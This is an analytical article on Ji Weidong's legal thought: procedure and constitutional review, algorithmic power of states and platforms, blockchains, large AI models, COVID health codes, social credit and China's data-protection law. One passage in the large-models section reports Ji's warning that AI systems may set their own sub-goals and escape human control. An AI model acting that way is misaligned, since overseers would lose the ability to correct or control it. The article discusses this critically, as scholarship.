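# Ji Weidong on algorithmic power, data rights and constitutional order

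## Ji Weidong and the legal ideas he starts from

Ji Weidong (季衛東) is a Chinese legal sociologist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who writes about algorithmic power, the ability to direct people's choices and opportunities through data and automated decisions. Both states and companies can hold this power. Ji pictures it as an "Algorithmic Leviathan", a sovereign state whose power works through digital systems, and asks what law can do to restrain it.

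Ji came to the subject late. By 2018 he had been writing about court procedure and constitutions for a quarter of a century, first from Japan and then from Shanghai. He brought to it the convictions that fair procedure is the core of the rule of law and that a constitution exists to limit the people who govern.

### Career

Ji earned his first law degree at Peking University in 1983, then a master's degree (1987) and a doctorate (1993) at Kyoto University, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's faculty page, *Ji Weidong*. He was a visiting scholar at Stanford Law School in 1991–1992 and taught at Kobe University from 1996 to 2008. His interest in procedure goes back to Kyoto. Yasuhei Taniguchi, who calls himself a proceduralist and Ji's former mentor there, singled out the chapter on procedure when he endorsed Ji's English essays.

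Ji moved to Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2008 as dean of its law school and held the post until 2018. He now presides over the university's China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies, which studies law as a social practice, and directs its Center for AI Governance and Law. He also chairs the Association for Computational Law, a branch of the China Computer Federation, co-chairs the board of the United Nations University's Global AI Network, and advises the expert committee of Shanghai's national pilot zone for AI development. Ji is therefore an insider in the Chinese AI programme, with seats on bodies that promote and steer it.

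### Procedure as the core of the rule of law

Procedure here means how officials reach a decision: who must receive notice, who may speak, what reasons the judge must give and how the loser can contest the result. Lawyers call fair procedure due process. Ji argued for it in a 1993 article, "The Significance of Legal Procedure", and gave a 2004 book nearly the same title.

Ji began from a diagnosis of Chinese legal tradition. Jiang Yuhao sums it up as one power and many norms in *在啟蒙傳統中的新憲政論* ("A New Constitutionalism in the Enlightenment Tradition"), a review of the 2005 edition of Ji's *New Views on Constitutionalism*. The ruler held authority, and nothing above him checked it. Among his subjects, people in a dispute could appeal to human feeling, reason or statute as it suited them, and no rule fixed the terms of their bargaining. On this view, uncertainty at both levels explains why dynasties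 swung between order and chaos and why private disputes could never be finally settled. Ji's remedy was to place neutral, fixed rules of procedure between coercion and consent. People could still bargain and hold different values, but officials would have less room for arbitrary decisions.

Qin Tiezheng (2003), in *法學家的現實挑戰* ("The Practical Challenge for Jurists"), reconstructs how Ji thought formal procedure could restrain the powerful. A legal procedure first sets aside the parties' differences of rank, so that both enter on formally equal terms. Since nobody can know the result at the outset, each side has some hope of winning and a reason to take part. As the parties help to produce a decision, step by step, they lose the freedom to disown it, which Ji compares to a silkworm trapping itself in its own cocoon. Qin adds that procedure is politically useful because it turns what would otherwise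 be a direct clash with the authorities into a legal question. People can then raise it without challenging anyone's right to rule.

In their exchange, the parties may also raise ideas of law that suit a changing society better than the statute does. Ji developed this point into his concept of legal argumentation (*falü yilun*), the exchange of reasons by which parties and judges settle what the law requires. The title of his 2025 book, *Procedure and Argumentation*, pairs this concept with procedure.

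Ji (2003), *憲政的規範結構* ("The Normative Structure of Constitutionalism"), gives his legal ideas a philosophical basis. European lawyers once judged statutes against natural law, a standard outside the state that came from God or nature. As that belief weakened, a replacement was needed, and Ji proposes procedure. He describes a loop in which a motion to amend the constitution depends on voting rules, judges review whether those rules are constitutional, the legislature makes the rules that judges follow, and the voting rules bind the legislature. In his account, the loop does not rely on an outside standard, and its results deserve obedience because each step follows fair rules and remains open to correction.

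Ji concedes that fair procedure leaves the substance of a decision open, and that a judgment still relies on some general agreement in the community or on its historical traditions. This is a large concession, because a bad law can pass through a fair procedure, and because procedure is attractive where people disagree about ends but still depends on some agreement among them. His later article *重新認識法律意識形態* ("Rethinking Legal Ideology") sets out four rival grounds for legitimate rule in China: natural law and social contract, cultural tradition, a communitarian public philosophy, and historical materialism. He again gives fair procedure the demanding role of the institutional base that holds them together.

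### A constitution as a limit on power

Ji wrote that liberty and democracy both depend on whether rights can resist power. He made this point in *亦論制度創新及自組織機制* (1996) ("More on Institutional Innovation and Self-Organisation"), a reply to the scholar Cui Zhiyuan in *Twenty-First Century*, the Hong Kong journal where Ji published most of his constitutional essays.

The fullest early statement came two years later in Ji (1998), *憲政的復權* ("The Restoration of Constitutionalism"). Ji starts from James Madison's remark that a government must be able to control the governed and must then control itself. He argues that liberal constitutional government is the best arrangement so far for doing both. People obey the law, which secures their freedom and also binds their rulers. Courts make this work in practice, because a citizen can sue an official or challenge a regulation under the constitution.

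Ji holds that consent counts as a ground of legitimate rule only where institutions also protect dissent. Despots can claim consent too, since the subjects in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* consent to an absolute sovereign, and the German jurist Carl Schmitt treated a crowd's acclamation of its leader as a kind of consent. Ji therefore tests a system by how far it tolerates dissent, above all political opposition.

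In the same essay, Ji proposed eight groups of amendments to the Chinese constitution, including a real separation of party and government, direct election of township heads, freedom of the press, a system of constitutional review and clearer rules for the transfer of power at the top. He opposed scrapping the existing text because of cost and continuity. He observed that most abuses already violated it, so the first step was to defend it.

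By 2003 he had added a comparison of two models of legal order. Western constitutional systems divide power among several branches but arrange their norms in a pyramid with the constitution at the top. China concentrated power while its norms circulated and turned into one another, like the two halves of the yin-yang diagram. Ji still saw a place for constitutional government in China. He argued that a constitution that people constantly reinterpret and amend is itself a circular process, and that a country without the pyramid needs judicial review all the more. He paired review with a right of resistance, which lets citizens refuse their legal duties when the state gravely violates human dignity or the constitution and no legal remedy remains. His precedent was the clause that West Germany added to its Basic Law in 1968.

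Ji (2002), *漸進改革的新動力* ("New Momentum for Gradual Reform"), set out a plan for getting there. It traced how Chinese court reform began as a modest effort to save money and clear backlogs by making the parties prove their own facts. This led, step by step, to demands for professional judges and independent courts. But Ji reported from his own interviews that some people's congress deputies had taken bribes from litigants to put pressure on judges. In response, he proposed a constitutional committee equal in rank to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. It would review the Standing Committee's laws and all lower rules, but not the basic statutes that the full Congress passes. Later it would become a constitutional court, which citizens could reach through the ordinary courts.

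### The Chinese setting

China has not created such a court. Its judges cannot strike down statutes. The power to interpret the constitution belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the national legislature between its annual sessions. The committee also reviews lower rules, such as cabinet and local regulations, and can annul them. Ji objected in 2003 that a legislature can only interpret in the abstract, by adding to the text or altering it, which makes interpretation hard to tell apart from amendment.

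In 2001 the Supreme People's Court tried an indirect way of enforcing the constitution. In the *Qi Yuling* case, it treated the constitutional right to education as enforceable in a civil suit, after someone had violated that right by misusing the claimant's name. The decision set off years of debate about using the constitution in ordinary litigation, and the court withdrew it in 2008, as Brang recounts in *The Dilemmas of Self-Assertion*. Brang also describes a group of Chinese scholars who, from the mid-2000s, attacked court-centred constitutionalism as a naive belief that liberal institutions can take root through textual interpretation and stronger judges.

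That objection applies only partly to Ji's 2002 plan, because he built it out of existing Chinese bodies and warned that court reform would stall if the political system stayed the same. The events of 2008 support his warning. They also leave a gap in his theory of procedure, since the loop he described needs someone with the authority to review the rules, and the courts lack that authority.

Open discussion then narrowed. A reviewer of *China's Journey Toward the Rule of Law* (2013) in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies* noted that universities had received word that academics should not talk about the constitution and constitutionalism. The political scientist He Baogang (2019), in *黨國體制中的憲政問題* ("The Problem of Constitutionalism in the Party-State"), dates a general ban on the term "constitutionalism" in mainland China to 2013 and says that authors had to delete it from books and articles.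 He himself had to change "constitutional construction" to "rule-of-law construction" in one of his titles for a mainland journal.

Ji's vocabulary is therefore poor evidence of whether his views have changed. If a mainland article written after 2013 uses "rule of law" where his 1998 essay used "constitutionalism", the word alone doesn't show whether Ji or an editor chose it. It would be rash to conclude either that he has given up his earlier programme or that he is concealing one. His published arguments, read with their dates, are a safer guide. Shanghai Jiao Tong University still lists *New Views on Constitutionalism* among his publications.

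### Two models of the rule of law

In October 2020, Ji wrote again for *Twenty-First Century*, for its thirtieth anniversary. *為了二十一世紀的制度範式創新* ("For a Paradigm Innovation in Institutions in the Twenty-First Century") (Ji, 2020) restates his older contrast between China and the West and then turns to digital technology.

As Ji describes it, the modern model of law has aimed for some three centuries to protect individual freedom, so it concentrates on limiting the state. Rules fix rights and duties in advance, and independent courts apply them through fair procedure and give reasons. Citizens drive enforcement by going to court when someone infringes their rights. In pursuing their private interests, they also serve the public by checking that others keep the law. Even a lawyer who argues only for a client is, in effect, monitoring legality case by case.

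Ji traces the other model to Legalism, the ancient Chinese school of statecraft that relied on strict law and official control. In this model, the state limits the power of social groups, and justice means curbing the strong and helping the weak get redress. Special officials answer questions about what the rules require, and layers of administrative supervisors look for violations from the top down. Ji lists three drawbacks of this system. Supervisors multiply, the expense keeps rising, and supervisors acquire too much discretion. Rulers therefore left minor cases to mediation and justified the outcomes by the consent of the parties and the approval of the community.

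| | Modern model | Legalist model |
|---|---|---|
| Whose power the law mainly limits | The state's | That of groups in society |
| Who enforces it | Citizens, through courts | Layers of official supervisors |
| What justifies a decision | Prior rules, fair procedure, reasons | Consent of the parties, approval of the community |

These are ideal types, and Ji offers them in two paragraphs without cases or figures. His own earlier work blurs the line between them. In 1998 he observed that the general trend of the twentieth century was towards the "administrative state", citing France, Germany and Japan, and that the growth of executive power had become a central worry there too. The contrast is more useful as a way of asking, about any system, who can notice a breach of the law and act on it.

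Ji then argues that the two models have been converging in practice. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments everywhere put more emphasis on security and prevention. Police in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles used cameras, location data and AI to predict crime, and Chinese investigators adopted 5G networks for searches and arrests. Ji thinks such methods encourage a presumption of guilt. The epidemic strengthened the trend, and he cites health codes as the Chinese example. He sees a legal order taking shape around automated monitoring, which he calls machine bureaucracy, and around algorithms whose design is hard to explain.

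In 2003 Ji saw procedure and constitutional review as a bridge between the Chinese and Western traditions. By 2020 digital control was bringing the two traditions together instead, in a form much closer to Legalism. Automated monitoring allows supervision from above with far fewer staff. Enforcement from below becomes harder, because citizens who cannot find out why a system made a decision have little to put before a court. Ji's later work therefore examines technical due process, which applies the demands of fair procedure to software.

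### Writings on AI and data

Ji's publications on these subjects include:

- 2020: *Legal Changes in the AI Era* (editor)
- 2020: "For a Paradigm Innovation in Institutions in the Twenty-First Century", *Twenty-First Century*
- 2023: *The Order of the Metaverse*
- 2024: *Computational Law and Data Ethics* (editor)
- 2024: *Information and Legal Reasoning in AIoT* (editor)

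## How states, platforms and AI models gain algorithmic power

Ji's fullest account of who gains power from digital technology is *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*, published in the *Asian Journal of Law and Society* in 2025. It describes a contest between the sovereign state and four newer powers: online platforms, individuals who deal through blockchains, people who run automated players, and large AI models. The state at first loses power to them, but then adopts digital tools itself and emerges stronger.

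Ji starts from the absolute sovereign of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who is not a party to the people's contract and so is not limited by it. Western Europe later limited sovereign power through rights, parliaments and divided powers. China first encountered that legal order through unequal treaties and foreign courts on its soil, and Ji thinks this left a lasting tension between defending sovereignty and limiting it. In his view, the Chinese revolution of the twentieth century built a state that for a while tried to extend its power to people's thoughts as well as their private lives.

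### Platforms

A platform is an online service that sets and enforces rules for those who trade or communicate on it. Ji traces the power of platforms to American law. In 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act freed online services from liability for what their users post. A copyright statute then protected search engines and storage services that remove infringing material when notified, and courts extended the immunity to other fields. Companies could now host other people's speech and trade with little legal risk. They accumulated data and used it to predict what users wanted and to steer them. They also began to regulate conduct through code and technical standards, and so turned from carriers of information into managers of communities.

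Ji compares this legal protection to sovereign immunity and the platforms to the East India Company. The comparison is loose, because Congress can amend Section 230 and judges can narrow it. By his own account, American courts had been reading such protections more narrowly since 2008, and a House committee opened an antitrust investigation of the largest technology companies in 2019. His explanation of how platforms gain power is more convincing than the analogy. A company that hosts the dealings of millions of people has to make rules for them, and the law had reduced the legal risk of hosting.

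China gave its own companies similar room to grow, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu became giants. Ji observes that they regulated trade in the government's place and changed how Chinese society issues money, rates credit and imposes sanctions. Courts asked Alibaba's Sesame Credit, a private scoring service, to help enforce judgments. The government began to change its policy in 2018, amid concern about market dominance and personal data, and cracked down on the largest platforms in 2020. It still wanted the growth they brought, so it kept supporting the platform economy. Ji names no fine, statute or company in his account of the crackdown, and a reader cannot tell from it how much power moved from the platforms to the state.

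### Blockchains and bots

Ji most fears that states and platforms will join forces, since together they would control both social life and trade. He looks to the blockchain for a way out. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which lets people exchange money or records without a bank or platform in between. Bitcoin put the idea into practice in 2009, and later systems added smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. Such systems could let individuals control their own data and online identity. Ji calls this a move from state sovereignty to individual sovereignty and expects it to change the principles of social order.

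Ji's next example weakens that hope. Many blockchain games include bots, programs that play on a user's behalf. Most games forbid them, but where the rules allow them, a small group can install bots on many computers and monopolise the game's resources. Ji calls such groups "privatised Algorithmic Leviathans". The shared ledger records who owns the resources but does not give players equal means of acquiring them.

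Ji predicts that algorithmic power may come to dominate democratic politics, but games are a narrow base for that conclusion. He also mentions, without giving a source, that AI and bots are said to have influenced the 2020 American presidential election.

Ji also makes a mistake about Bitcoin's creator, known as Satoshi Nakamoto. He writes in a footnote that Elon Musk revealed Nakamoto to be a fiction, with a name assembled from Samsung, Toshiba, Nakamichi and Motorola. Futurism (2022) reported that Musk had only posted someone else's meme, without comment, and that it seemed to come from a 2017 blog post. Nakamoto's identity is still unknown, according to *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* ("The Bitcoin Founder Whose True Face Nobody Knows") (Huxiu, 2026). The error does not damage Ji's argument, but the real story would have helped it. Huxiu puts Nakamoto's holdings at an estimated 1.1 million bitcoins,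 so a system without a central authority may have left one unknown party with an enormous fortune.

### Large models

Ji draws his evidence on large AI models from China in 2023, when the number of models launched there rose from 79 in May to 238 by the end of October. Ji warns that chat services collect more information about their users than search engines did, so the companies that run them could steer people against their own interests. He also warns that models produce confident-sounding falsehoods, raise disputes over intellectual property, and may expose secrets, sway public opinion or weaken a state's security.

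Ji's argument about control begins with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Because much of our use of language is unconscious, programmers cannot write out all its rules. Developers instead let a neural network adjust its internal weights until its errors shrink, and they found that accuracy jumps when the network becomes much larger. People therefore no longer design the features, the patterns by which the system sorts its input. Ji concludes that the system has begun to shape itself, that it will set its own sub-goals, and that it may escape human control with values very different from ours.

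The conclusion about goals does not follow from the point about features. A program that learns to recognise faces finds its own features, but people still choose its training target. Ji needs a separate argument, for instance that a system working on an assigned task may adopt intermediate aims its developers never specified. AI safety researchers make that argument, and his warning could rest on it.

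### How the state returns

Ji warns that the spread of rival systems could lead to a "war of all models against all models", a play on Hobbes's state of nature. He describes a Chinese response to each challenger.

| Challenger | How it gains power | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Data and services on which others depend | Antitrust action and tighter legal control |
| Individuals on blockchains | Direct exchange without an intermediary | Strict regulation and a "sovereign blockchain" |
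| People who run bots | Automated play that corners digital resources | Protective settings and countermeasures |
| Large models | Wide use, and learning that people cannot fully specify | Shared computing, base models and national standards |

A white paper on blockchain in the city of Guiyang introduced the idea of the sovereign blockchain in 2016. Like other blockchains, it is a shared ledger that is hard to tamper with, but the government can supervise it and intervene. A national committee on scientific terms defined it in 2017 as a ledger with national sovereignty as its precondition. Its rules combine code with law, and it has several centres, unlike Bitcoin, which has none.

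This design removes much of what drew Ji to blockchains, which he valued because no third party needs exclusive access to people's data. The sovereign version again gives one party special powers. His evidence comes largely from people who promote the idea, including an executive at a Guiyang institute, so it shows their intentions better than how widely the system is used.

Ji contrasts this policy with American law, but a second footnote is wrong here. It says Congress passed the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act on 26 July 2023, whereas ProPublica's *H.R.1747* (2023) records only a 29–21 committee vote that day. The bill would exempt blockchain developers and service providers from registering as money transmitters if they never hold customers' funds. It would turn existing Treasury guidance into statute, according to Tom Emmer's office in *Emmer Bill to Support Digital Assets Passes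 Financial Services Committee* (2023). In June 2025 Emmer's office announced that a committee had approved parts of the bill within a larger one, the CLARITY Act. That act was still pending in October 2026 after the Senate voted 49–50 on a motion to take it up, as EconoTimes reported in *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). A weaker form of Ji's contrast still holds, because the Treasury had taken the lenient view since 2013.

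The Chinese state also offered help to developers of large models. Ji reports that in April 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up a consortium to link the country's supercomputing centres into one national service. In July a national standards group for large models began work, led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and others. Leading companies would concentrate on models for particular industries, while the state promoted general-purpose base models that others could build on. Ji agrees that sharing makes economic sense because it avoids duplicated investment. He adds that the plan protects digital sovereignty (a state's claim to control data, networks and AI within its territory) and concentrates power.

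Beijing still needed Baidu and Alibaba three years after it moved to restrain them and other big platforms, and both companies were helping to write national standards.

Ji calls the outcome a paradox. "Digital sovereignty" refers both to a state's fear of losing control online and to a state that has taken digital form and gained new strength. He saw both sides in Shanghai's 2022 lockdown, when health codes and phone pop-ups confined people to their homes while residents organised their own food deliveries and virus testing.

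The paradox weakens once we separate a state's monopoly on making rules from its reach into people's lives. A government can lose some of that monopoly to companies while learning more about its citizens and acting on them faster. Ji's Chinese cases fit this reading well. They also suggest that citizens may gain nothing when the state loses some of its monopoly, because they then answer to a company as well as to the government.

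### Accelerationism and the company-run state

Ji is still interested in order without a single centre. In *Interactive Relationship and Law in the Metaverse*, Ji (2025) looks for the basis of law in people's dealings with one another in shared virtual worlds. Code and smart contracts would link these worlds to the society outside and combine with law in various ways. He derives twelve legal propositions from this picture. He also expects consumers and distributed autonomous organisations (groups that govern themselves through shared code) to transform the principles of order. But as the bots in his earlier article suggest, if code connects people to the law, those who write the code or can afford to automate their dealings start with an advantage.

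Ji describes the metaverse as a rhizome, the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's term for a network with no top or root. Ji (2026) uses the same image in *加速主義：數字時代的「華盛頓共識2.0」？* ("Accelerationism: A 'Washington Consensus 2.0' for the Digital Age?"), which examines accelerationism with concern. The movement's doctrines would speed up technology and capitalism instead of restraining them.

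In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land proposed pushing the existing social system to its limit until it dissolved. The movement around this idea later split. On the left, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued in 2013 that capitalism holds technology back, and wanted to accelerate it to bring about social change. Land moved to the right and took up the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American software engineer and blogger.

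According to Ji, Yarvin and Land believe that the media, universities and elites enforce a creed of universal values with Protestant roots. They call this system "the Cathedral" and would replace it with a state run like a company. A chief executive would rule, and technology founders and investors would lead. Decisions would follow market signals, technical systems or even algorithms instead of public opinion. Their models include Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai, and Land settled in Shanghai. Land prefers "exit" to "voice", meaning that people who dislike their government should leave instead of protesting. He treats free exit as the only universal human right.

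Land's programme is hard to reconcile with Ji's theory of procedure. A fair hearing needs parties who stay, argue and accept the result as binding, and in 1998 Ji judged governments by how much opposition they tolerate. A company-run state could meet Land's standard while refusing to listen to anyone. Many of its subjects would also be unable to leave, because they lacked the money or no other country would admit them.

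Ji claims that accelerationism formally entered the centre of power in the White House in January 2025. He points to the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump created at Musk's suggestion to shrink the federal bureaucracy, and to the pardon of Ross Ulbricht, the founder of an online drug market. Yarvin was a guest of honour at an inauguration party, and Vice President J. D. Vance has spoken approvingly of him. These facts show that Yarvin had access to the administration and sympathy within it, but they are weaker evidence that his theory caused the policies, since American conservatives wanted a smaller federal government long before he started blogging.

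Ji then turns to effective accelerationism, a newer and more optimistic school that wants to build artificial general intelligence as fast as possible. He sees its influence in the White House's AI plans of July 2025 and March 2026, and in a bill passed by the House of Representatives in May 2025 that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, which Silicon Valley leaders and White House advisers had backed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Trump signed the bill without the ban on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

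Ji's essay came out eleven months after that vote and does not mention it. The episode supports part of his case, because large companies and the president's advisers wanted the same thing, but an elected chamber refused them almost unanimously. The ban also fits poorly with Yarvin's programme of dividing sovereignty among many small city-states, because it would have taken power from the American states.

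Ji also reports a common view that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and even Musk are important supporters of effective accelerationism. Later events make this view hard to maintain about Altman. In November 2026 Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web reported the proposal in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get". In December Reuters reported, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that six companies, including OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors.

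Ji could not have known of either event when he wrote his essay, though a footnote mentions that American agencies grew uneasy and began to intervene after Anthropic released Claude Mythos in April 2026. Unconditional acceleration is therefore a poor description of American policy at the end of 2026. His older worry about an alliance of state and companies holds up better, since the White House and six companies settled the audit commitments by voluntary agreement rather than by statute.

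### What "Leviathan" explains and what it blurs

Digital power resembles Hobbes's Leviathan in that it draws its strength from the people it rules. Users supply the data and accept the rules, usually for convenience or safety. Calling this power a Leviathan also draws attention to its size, so a company cannot escape scrutiny merely because it is private.

Ji applies Hobbes's Leviathan to the Chinese state, to an alliance of states and platforms, and to players who use bots to corner a game's resources. These call for different remedies, because a state can imprison people, a platform can shut them out of a market, and a bot owner can spoil a game. Hobbes's argument also depends on there being only one Leviathan, because several without a common superior would be back in the state of nature.

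Sun and Xiao (2024), in *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, draw distinctions that Ji's metaphor lacks. They separate "digital private power", which companies hold, from "digital public power", which the state holds. Platforms gain power by owning infrastructure that other businesses need, using their position in one market to win another, and exploiting what they know about users. State power grows for other reasons, such as the wish for efficiency and the ready excuse of public safety. Sun and Xiao agree with Ji that technology can either strengthen or weaken the state, but they treat the outcome as a policy choice. Well-designed systems could flatten hierarchies and leave officials fewer chances to extract favours.

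Their division also helps to assign responsibility. A government must answer for its automated decisions, and the supplier shares liability. When a platform acts in the state's place, both are responsible. Sun and Xiao are more trusting. They say that countries under the rule of law can control public power because they make decisions rationally, whereas Ji's work on constitutional review starts from the observation that officials need an outside check.

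Two other Chinese scholars, Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun, reject the division into public and private. Their 2026 paper *数字权力的“第三领域”属性* ("The 'Third Realm' Attribute of Digital Power") borrows the idea of a third realm from the historian Philip Huang, who used it for the space between village mediation and the formal courts, where much of Qing-dynasty China settled its civil disputes. Zhou and Huang place digital power in a similar space between the state and private life. They argue that it arises from the combination of data, algorithms and platform design, and that no person or institution has to direct it. A trending-topics list, for example, decides which issues the public sees. They want new rights and duties to match this "middle power", though they concede that so far the concept only classifies this power and has no direct legal effect.

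Zhou and Huang describe a housing compound where a face-recognition gate automatically restricts entry for owners who have not paid their property fees. They hold that the technical system itself exercises the power here, not the government or the management company. Yet someone decided to connect the gate to the payment records, and someone benefits when the owners pay. Sun and Xiao cite research on government algorithms which found that people set the rules before technicians code them. That finding is a better starting point for an owner locked out of the compound, who needs someone to complain to.

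The third-realm account is more convincing for the large models that worry Ji. When a model acts in a way that neither its developer nor its user chose, nobody set the particular rule it followed. But a company still decided to train the model and put it on the market, and a court can ask what the company knew about the risks.

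## Surveillance, social credit and data rights

During the COVID-19 epidemic, the Chinese state could follow the movements of hundreds of millions of people and use their phones to decide where they were allowed to go. In *疫情監控* ("Epidemic Surveillance"), Ji (2020) compares ways of containing the virus and argues that constant monitoring challenges a system of rights built on privacy and individual freedom, and that the rule of law is quietly changing with it.

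### From the watchtower to the phone

In the late eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the Panopticon, a circular prison in which a guard in a central tower could see into every cell without being seen. Since the prisoners never knew when he was looking, they had to behave as if he always was. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later used the design to explain how modern institutions discipline people without much open force.

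Ji argues that smartphones have replaced the single watchtower with a "trap of sight", in which people carry the tools of observation themselves. He describes a contest over privacy and freedom in which government and society each try to make the other transparent.

Law has traditionally judged what people do. With digital monitoring, Ji writes, the state also measures their bodies, predicts their motives and tracks their daily activities. All of these are harder to contest than an accusation. Someone accused of breaking a rule can deny the act or dispute the rule. Someone with a high temperature has done nothing wrong, but can ask for a second reading. Someone predicted to cause trouble has no act to deny or measurement to check.

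Five years later, in *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*, Ji used the image differently. There the trap consists of sensors that scan society like millions of eyes, and it fulfils Bentham's plan instead of replacing it. The two versions are compatible if we distinguish collecting data from deciding how to act on it. Phones, cameras and gate checks collect data in many places, but a few central systems combine it and determine the consequences.

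The later article also casts doubt on how mutual the contest is, because Ji observes that algorithms are becoming harder to understand while people are becoming easier to see. Citizens can film a police officer, but filming does not reveal the rule by which a database flagged someone.

### Care and control

Ji draws on David Lyon of Queen's University in Canada, who has studied surveillance since the 1980s, to explain why people tolerate so much of it. Lyon describes a "surveillance culture" in which the public takes part. People count their own steps and wear bracelets that record their heart rate, while companies monitor customers and governments try to predict crime. Because much of this promises health, safety or convenience, people cooperate with those watching them, and care becomes hard to separate from control. Ji adds that fear of infection greatly increased people's tolerance of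 surveillance and even gave it a flavour of democratic participation.

Using a health code was less voluntary than wearing a step counter, which people can take off if they dislike it, because a resident who refused the code could not board a train. Ji argued in 1998 that consent counts only where institutions also protect dissent, a test that applies here. Many people cooperated with epidemic controls, but when refusal carries a penalty, it is difficult to tell whether they accepted the controls or saw no alternative.

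### The health code

From early 2020, Chinese cities gave residents a coloured code on their phones. Local systems set the colour by combining what users declared about their health and travel with official records, location data and, later, test results. Green let the holder pass, while yellow or red brought restrictions such as quarantine. In *Rule by Algorithm* (2025), a study of how algorithms take over the work of law in China, Michelle Miao writes that the colour determined whether people could take public transport, enter a hospital or move between neighbourhoods.

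Suppose a woman eats at a restaurant on the same evening as an infected person. The health code system links her to the restaurant and turns her code red, and the next morning a guard turns her away from the station. In ordinary law, one official would make a rule, another would apply it to her, and she could ask a court to review the decision. Miao points out that the code combines making and enforcing the rule in one automatic act. The guard cannot change the colour, and the woman may not know which record caused it, so she cannot say what is wrong with it.

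Officials could also use the health code for purposes unrelated to infection. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 depositors of rural banks that had frozen withdrawals. Some of the depositors had travelled to the city to demand their money. The authorities punished five officials after a public outcry.

Ji wrote in October 2020, in *為了二十一世紀的制度範式創新*, that health codes in many provinces and cities had already gone beyond their original purpose and time limit and become something like a permanent digital identity card. Governments had linked them to "one-stop" online services, so people could use the same code to enter a building and to deal with the administration.

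China dropped most health-code checks in December 2022, ending the everyday use of the codes to stop people at gates, and closed a separate national travel-history code that month. Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, announced in March 2023 that it had destroyed more than a billion items of epidemic data. Shanghai, however, kept its code as a general pass for services such as public transport and medical care, much as Ji had expected. Such a pass is useful and need not restrict anyone, but it still links a person and a phone to many public services, and a later government could use that link for control without building a new system.

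### Sesame Credit and the government's system

Sesame Credit, the private scoring service tied to Alipay, affects which services people can get and at what price. Ji reports that a score can influence whether a user can rent a car, stay in a hotel, buy insurance or a home, or travel abroad. In 2015 the Supreme People's Court signed a cooperation agreement with Sesame Credit, aiming to use data on people's assets, spending and whereabouts to freeze property during lawsuits and enforce judgments.

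Courts had a good reason to want this help, since a creditor who wins a case gains nothing if the debtor hides the money. The arrangement also differs from the health code because a court has already heard the parties before it enforces a judgment. Freezing assets during a lawsuit is more troubling, because the court has not yet ruled. Still, users gave their data to a payment company for commercial purposes, and the agreement made it available for state coercion. Ji doesn't ask whether the users had agreed to this second use.

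Ji's article does not discuss the government's social credit system, which foreign writers often confuse with Sesame Credit. The government's system is a set of blacklists, records and ratings, and it gives citizens no single national score. Its best-known blacklist names people who can obey a court judgment but refuse to, and courts can bar them from flights and high-speed trains.

The system's current framework follows a 23-measure plan that the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in March 2025. A national catalogue sets out what public bodies may record, and a national list sets out the penalties they may impose, though local regulations can add to both. Under the plan, authorities are also to make it easier for people and companies to repair their records.

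According to Miao, local and departmental schemes in practice give people and businesses with good records faster administrative approvals, better credit terms and public praise. Those with bad records may lose access to government contracts or suffer damage to their reputation.

| | Health code | Sesame Credit | Social credit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Local governments | A private company | Government bodies and courts |
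| What it judges | Risk of infection | Reliability in payment and trade | Compliance with laws, contracts and judgments |
| Main effect | Permission to move | Access to commercial services | Blacklisting, restrictions and rewards |

### Ji's case for data rights

Ji calls privacy the basis of all freedoms. AI systems improve by collecting more data, so their operators always have a reason to exceed the limits on what they may know about a person. Ji also asks who owns the economic value of data and whether companies share it fairly. He hopes blockchains will give individuals both control over their data and a protected claim to its value.

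These two aims can conflict. A right to keep information private protects people best when it is hard to give up, but a right to profit from data is worth little unless people can sell their data. Those who need money would have the strongest reason to sell, and might then have the least privacy. Ji published an article on the subject in *Political Science and Law* in 2021, *數據保護權的多維視角* ("Multiple Perspectives on the Right to Data Protection"). The Chinese legislature passed a statute on the first of these aims that same year.

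### The Personal Information Protection Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021. Wang Qinghua (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释* ("A Systematic Interpretation of the Right to Personal Information"), sets out the rights the law creates. Individuals have the right to know about and decide on the use of their information, see and copy it, have errors corrected, have it deleted, and move it to another service under conditions set by the internet regulator. They may sue a holder of their information that refuses such a request.

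Wang treats access as the core of these rights, because people who can see their records can check whether the holder collected too much data or used it for another purpose. Deletion lets a person escape an old judgment. An earlier credit reporting regulation required agencies to remove negative information from their services five years after the conduct or event ended.

The law gives stronger protection to sensitive information, including biometric data, medical records, financial accounts and whereabouts. A holder must have a specific purpose, a sufficient need and protective measures to use it. Health codes relied on two of these categories, health and location. But the law allows exceptions to consent, including for public health emergencies, so a right to refuse would not have stopped the codes.

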